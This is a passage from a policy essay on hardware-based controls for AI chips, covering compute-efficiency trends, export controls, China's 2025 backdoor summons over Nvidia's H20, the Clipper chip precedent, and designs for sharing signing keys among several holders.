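CNAS estimated that development would take 18 months to four years. If the hardware then took four more years to spread, a programme that began in January 2027 would finish between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035.

By then, the capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would be much easier to reproduce. Even at the slowest rate in the table above, 1,000 chips would need only four weeks to four months. At a threefold yearly improvement for eight years, one server with eight H100s could do it in about 55 days. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but it suggests that hardware controls begun now would mostly come too late for the capabilities of today's leading models, so their value would depend on later, larger ones.

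CNAS would begin with firmware on exported chips, which shortens the wait at the price of weaker protection until better hardware arrives.

Efficiency gains also prolong the problem of chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne's estimate that older chips stay useful for three to four years applies only to the most advanced training. For a fixed capability, old chips become more useful each year until they wear out. If methods improve threefold a year, then three years from now 1,000 uncontrolled chips could do what takes 27,000 today.

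American law also can't require Chinese designers to build American controls into their chips. The CNAS plan depends on a few allied countries controlling the supply chain for the most advanced chips. As of 2023, Taiwan's TSMC dominated the manufacture of these chips, and its only rivals were Samsung and Intel.

Experts disagree about how long this will last. According to one assessment Ansari collects, China is generations behind in some of the most important manufacturing equipment. According to another, it is years or even decades from independence. According to a third, Chinese chips are approaching the performance of recent Western designs. All three may be true, since a country can make a good chip without being able to make millions of them cheaply.

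A slower chip is also less of a handicap than it sounds. If a Chinese chip did a third of the work of an American one, its owner could use three times as many chips, or wait about a year for methods that reach the same capability with a third of the computation.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a strong model at a much lower cost than its American competitors. The paper attributes this to better memory management and synthetic training data. The case is good evidence that a shortage of chips encourages efficiency, but weaker evidence that advanced chips don't matter, because DeepSeek trained on Nvidia hardware. Avraham and colleagues describe how DeepSeek designed the training of its V3 model around unusually slow links between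 its chips.

Strict controls might also encourage rivals to build up their own chip industries. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls backfire in this way. Controls built into American chips could do the same if foreign buyers disliked them enough to accept slower chips without them. Ansari concludes that developing the hardware will take about as long as a few companies will continue to dominate chipmaking, so a slow start could waste the opportunity.

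### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at Georgia Tech, rejects the whole approach. According to Ansari, Mueller sees AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

His research group, the Internet Governance Project, has made a related case against a pause in AI development, which Anthropic had said in June 2026 would be a good option to have. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that a pause would need every government and computer company to take part, even though each could gain by defecting, and that nobody could force a powerful state to stop even if inspectors could reliably detect a violation. The group had tried to help set up a neutral international body for attributing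 cyberattacks, and learned that knowing what to do was easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

The political argument is strong, and better chips wouldn't answer it, since a state that makes its own could still leave the agreement.

The technical argument seems right for small models but too strong for the largest. Ordinary computers can run an 8-billion-parameter model, and a few hundred of them can train one. But leading developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips from very few suppliers, and a government can control those chips without controlling every laptop. Mueller's description becomes more accurate for any particular capability as it requires less computing power, because less specialised machines can then produce it.

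Meanwhile, the computation used for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If a leading run takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and that growth continues, a leading run in three years would take about 1.25 × 10²⁸. Finishing it in 107 days would take more than 3 million H100s, or a smaller but still very large number of newer chips. The 1,000 chips in the earlier example could match the old model in the same time, but not the new one.

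Training over the internet doesn't seem to be closing this gap yet. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did 15 months earlier, which also works out to roughly fivefold growth a year. A trend based on two runs is very uncertain, and a well-funded company that linked several of its own data centres could probably go much further than volunteers have. Ansari thinks large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if these methods keep scaling.

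### What a delay is worth

If new dangers appear first in the largest models, controls on large clusters can restrict them initially, but not forever. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report from August, sets out an economic framework in which each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, so a control can weaken even if the policy stays the same. The authorities then have more actors to restrain, and eventually there may be too many to manage.

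A simple calculation gives a sense of the time involved. If the cost falls threefold a year, a control that multiplies the cost by k delays each buyer by

t = ln k ÷ ln 3

years. A control that doubled the cost would buy about seven and a half months, and one that raised it tenfold would buy about two years. Suppose a capability costs $100 million when it first appears, and a criminal group can afford $4 million. Without controls, the group could buy it after about three years. If controls made it ten times as expensive, the group would have to wait about five. A state that could afford $1 billion wouldn't have to wait at all.

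Sytsma recommends investing in enforcement whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows. This supports at least some hardware mechanisms, since a chip that checks its own licence doesn't need an inspector for each new owner. But the argument applies only to owners whose chips have the mechanism, and only while breaking it remains expensive.

Sytsma would use the time to build safeguards and defences against the later steps between a capability and a harm. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as advice from a model, and some of those may stay scarce after the model is cheap. A hacker needs a flaw that nobody has repaired, so two extra years would help a hospital very little unless it used them to replace its old software.

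## Who holds the keys: backdoors, privacy and sovereignty

Whoever holds the signing key can control a chip that accepts only signed instructions. Every operating licence, rule update and off-switch depends on such a key, and one key may cover every chip of a given design. If a regulator licensed a million chips, the few people with access to its key could decide whether they ran.

How much power a key gives depends on what it signs, and a thief doesn't always gain the same power as the rightful holder.

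| What the key signs | What its rightful holder can do | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licences | Stop any chip by not renewing its licence | Let any chip run |
| Off commands | Stop any chip the command reaches | The same |
| Rule updates | Change what the chips may run | The same, if the update reaches them |
| Firmware | Change how the chips behave | The same, if someone installs it |

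Theft of the keys is the most familiar danger. In early 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, and criminals used them to make malicious programs look like Nvidia's. Those certificates covered Windows software, and a computer can be updated to reject a stolen certificate. A key built into a chip is harder to replace. Ansari notes that the proposed embedded off-switches keep their public keys in memory that can't be changed after manufacture. A thief with the matching private key could license smuggled chips for as long as they worked, unless the designers had included a spare key.

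The rightful holder might also abuse the key. A government that promised to use licences only against smugglers could let another country's licences lapse during a trade dispute.

A legislature could also expand the purpose of the controls openly and legally, for example by deciding that chips licensed to prevent smuggling should also stop working if their owner owes taxes or trains models on pirated music. Nobody would have stolen the key, but the owners would have bought their chips on different terms. In all three cases the chip would carry out the command because the signature is valid, and storing the key more securely would help only against theft.

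### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security checks. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within American export limits, and the US government had lifted a ban on selling it to China about two weeks earlier.

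Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the Chinese regulator's statement, which cites American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also cites unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. The statement identifies no specific backdoor. The Chip Security Act, the bill behind the complaint, had not advanced since its introduction in May, so a proposal was enough for the regulator to summon Nvidia.

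Nvidia answered that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). A summons can lead to a formal review, though it is not a penalty under Chinese law. In 2023 the American memory maker Micron failed such a review seven weeks after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to drop its products.

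Five days after the summons, Nvidia published a longer reply in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Nvidia argues that a kill switch would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, but supports optional software that the user controls. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) treats the post as an appeal against location checks too, but the post concentrates on remote disabling and never discusses checks on exported chips.

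Nvidia's warning about single points of failure is sound, since one stolen key could affect every chip. Its attack on "secret" backdoors fits the American proposals less well, because Congress was debating them in public. Nvidia's chips already reject any firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, so their owners depend on a key they can't change. Owners can usually decline an update and keep using their chips, but under an operating licence they would need the key-holder's continuing approval.

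### From optional to compulsory tracking

In December 2025 Nvidia described its tracking software, later called Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service for data-centre operators. Nvidia said customers would install the software themselves, outsiders could inspect its code, and the software could read data about the chips but not change their settings. The company also said that no feature of its chips lets Nvidia "or a remote actor" disable them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*.

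The service became generally available in May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that by early November, cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it was making the software compulsory for some overseas cloud companies.

Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* calls the announcement a major policy shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for lighter export restrictions. The shift from the 2025 post is smaller, because the requirement adds no kill switch and the tracking still runs in software that the customer installs. But Nvidia had defended such software as optional and under the user's control, and the requirement now makes it mandatory for these customers.

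Fleet Intelligence is also a mild example of a tool whose purpose has expanded. Nvidia introduced it mainly to help customers find overheating or faulty chips, and within a year it was supporting export enforcement. The attestation keys it uses on newer chips have a similar history, since Nvidia promoted them as a way to protect customers' data. There may be good reasons for each step, but a buyer in 2025 could not have foreseen the 2026 rule from the product description.

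### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's post cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US government announced the chip in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while still letting investigators listen in. The National Security Agency designed it, and companies could choose whether to put it in their phones. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split between two agencies. Investigators with legal authority to tap a call could obtain both parts of the key and decrypt the call.

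To make this possible, the chip sent a block of data with each call that identified the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form. The receiving chip checked the block before it would decrypt anything. But the check used a number of only 16 bits, so a random block would pass once in

2¹⁶ = 65,536

attempts. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep generating false blocks until one passed. The user then had an encrypted call that the government couldn't open.

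Nvidia says researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties tamper with the system, but it leaves out that Blaze's attack let users escape the government's control without letting outsiders listen to their calls. As a precedent for AI chips, the attack is closer to an owner defeating a licence check than to a hacker finding a kill switch.

Clipper was also hard to sell. The encryption method was secret, so outsiders could not properly check it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that American agencies could tap, and anyone could get encryption software without a backdoor. Few people outside the government bought the phones, and officials abandoned the plan within a few years.

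The comparison with Clipper is strongest on foreign buyers' distrust, as the H20 dispute showed. It is weaker on privacy, because Clipper's keys could be used to decrypt people's conversations, while a key that only signs licences can't decrypt anything. A firmware key is more dangerous, since its holder might be able to load a program that copies the owner's data. Clipper was also easier to avoid, because people who disliked it could use free software instead. A company that dislikes controls on leading AI chips has very few other suppliers, and a law could require those suppliers to adopt the same controls.

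### Privacy, markets and dependence

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, has questioned the privacy of Nvidia's software, pointing out that the company's announcement didn't specify whether its location data came from "customer input, network data, cloud provider metadata, or other methods", according to Vietnam Star. The software also reports power use, memory traffic and the condition of the links between chips. These readings help engineers find faults, but they would also be useful to a rival or a foreign government, because workload classifiers use much the same signals to guess whether a customer is training a model.

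Nvidia and AMD object that tighter export controls could speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Both companies would lose sales under such controls, and they were not talking about locks inside chips. The objection would arguably apply even more to locks, because a buyer who can get a chip but doesn't trust it has a reason to look elsewhere.

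Events since then fit this prediction without proving it. Within two weeks of the summons, Beijing had urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A year later Nvidia told regulators that it had sold only small quantities to China because the Chinese government restricted sales, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*, a Romanian report based on the Associated Press. But Beijing also wants to support its own chip makers, and American officials had annoyed Chinese commentators by saying the H20 was outdated and would help hold back Huawei. Fear of backdoors may have been a pretext, or one reason among several.

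States that import chips worry mainly about depending on foreign suppliers. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers could control devices remotely through backdoors, and suggested using domestic chips and operating systems for the most sensitive jobs. Pan Helin, who advises China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice in CTILS's *Experts* (2025). The concern extends beyond China. Ansari counts sovereignty among the principal threats to hardware-based governance, and Gomes wants countries such as Brazil to have AI that a foreign company can't switch off. His own proposal, chips that lose capabilities unless they check in with an authority, would recreate the problem unless those countries had a say in choosing the authority.

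Some of Nvidia's own customers have objected that controls favour large companies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* reports a claim that Nvidia told cloud providers to lease its chips only to customers it had approved. Controls inside the chip could strengthen that influence, especially if the manufacturer also held the licensing key. They would also cost small operators more per chip. If compliance cost $300,000 a year in staff time, a company with 100,000 chips would pay $3 per chip, and one with 500 would pay $600.

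### Limiting what a key can do

The simplest answer is to build mechanisms that only report. If no command can disable the chip, a thief can't use one to shut down a hospital. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act seem to have accepted this argument in their clause on kill switches, although it makes enforcement weaker. Mechanisms that only report can still reveal business secrets.

Owner-controlled disclosure addresses part of that problem. The chip gives its signed report to the owner, who can read it before deciding whether to send it on. The report can be narrow, for example confirming that a chip is outside the restricted countries without giving its address. Fleet Intelligence partly works this way. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. But a customer who must accept audits or lose access to new chips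 has limited freedom to refuse.

Open designs let outsiders look for hidden functions. Ansari mentions recommendations to build the guarantee processor around OpenTitan or Caliptra, two published designs for a root of trust. Publishing a design makes a secret backdoor easier to find but doesn't keep an openly declared key from the wrong people. Likewise, anyone can inspect the program that collects data for Fleet Intelligence, but inspecting it doesn't show what Nvidia does with the data.

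Dalrymple goes further in the talk he gave as Davidad and argues that the device should be trustworthy to its owner as well as to governments. He divides security into confidentiality (nobody else can read the owner's data), integrity (nobody else can alter it) and availability (the owner can run a computation). He says the owner should keep control of the first two even after firmware updates. Governments should be able to restrict only availability, under disclosed rules and with no secret way to shut down someone's work.

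He also wants the device to work without sending anything out. For location checks, satellites could broadcast signed signals that the data centre receives over a one-way link. Since no report leaves the building, the chip would have to enforce the result itself, for example by refusing to run in a forbidden country. This design would protect the owner's secrets better than a reporting system, but it would require something quite close to the kill switch that Nvidia rejects.

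Dalrymple proposes updates that permanently narrow what later updates can do, to keep the controls from being extended to new purposes. For example, the key-holders could promise never to restrict medical research, and the chip would reject any later rule that did. But a mistake in such a promise could never be corrected, and someone would have to define medical research precisely enough for a chip to recognise it.

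Hardware controls might also reduce a country's dependence on a foreign supplier. Dalrymple describes agreements under which a country could run a shared model on its own hardware but not retrain it, and the country that supplied the model could not later withdraw access. A cloud account does not guarantee continued access. He would also include circuits for quantum-resistant signatures, in case a quantum computer becomes able to work out a private key while the chips are still in use.

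### Five key-holders

Sharing control among several key-holders protects against both theft and abuse. Suppose five organisations each have a key, and the chips accept a new rule only if at least three of them have signed it. Each chip checks three separate signatures, so nobody has to bring the keys together where a thief could copy them all.

To abuse the system, three of the five must collude. To block a rule, three must refuse, because two refusals would still leave three willing signers. In general, if k of n signatures are required, the number of refusals needed to block is

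n − k + 1 = 5 − 3 + 1 = 3

Changing the threshold makes one of these easier and the other harder.

| Signatures required out of five | Must collude to abuse | Must refuse to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The arrangement is very effective against unrelated thefts. If each key had a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of losing three or more would be about

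10 × 0.01³ = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, where 10 is the number of ways to choose three keys from five. But the risks may not be independent. If all five holders used the same brand of security device, one flaw could expose every key. If three of them were close allies, they might act as a single holder. Clipper needed two agencies to cooperate, but both belonged to the executive branch of the same government, so the split gave a suspicious citizen only limited reassurance.

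Blocking can also cause harm. Owners can carry on as before if the holders refuse to sign a new restriction, but their chips stop if the holders refuse to renew operating licences. Under a three-of-five rule, three governments could therefore shut down every licensed chip in the world by withholding their signatures.

A sensible design would probably set different thresholds for different jobs. If renewals needed only two signatures, four of the five holders would have to refuse before the chips stopped, but two corrupt holders could license smuggled chips. If new restrictions needed four signatures, any two holders could block one. Changing the list of key-holders also needs a high threshold, which Dalrymple calls "a quorum to change the quorum". Otherwise, three holders could vote out the other two and keep all the power.

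### Whether software controls avoid the problem

Cloud companies and AI developers already have comparable power over their customers. A developer can close an account, change the model or refuse to serve a country. Thieves can steal an administrator's password, just as they can steal a signing key. A company can also put a safety filter to new purposes more easily than a circuit, because it only has to update the filter.

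Software controls can be worse for privacy than controls built into chips. To screen for dangerous requests, the provider of a hosted model has to process what its customers write, and may keep a copy. An operating licence requires only the chip's identity and remaining allowance. A government that wants to restrict computing without reading anyone's conversations therefore has a reason to prefer the licence.

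Governments can use these existing powers too. The Commerce Department enforces its November 2026 rule on overseas rentals by licensing data centres, which needs no key in the chip.

Chip suppliers can already refuse to sell to a customer. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had put Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible smuggling, on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The listing cut off future deliveries, but the chips Megaspeed already had could keep working. If those chips had required an operating licence, whoever held the key could have stopped them too.

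The main power a hardware key adds is control over AI that organisations run on their own servers. A hospital that rents its AI can lose access if the provider closes its account, though it may be able to switch to another provider. Today it can avoid that risk by buying a server and running an open-weight model on it. If the server's chips needed a licence, the hospital would depend on the key-holder for as long as it used them, even if it changed its software or cloud provider.
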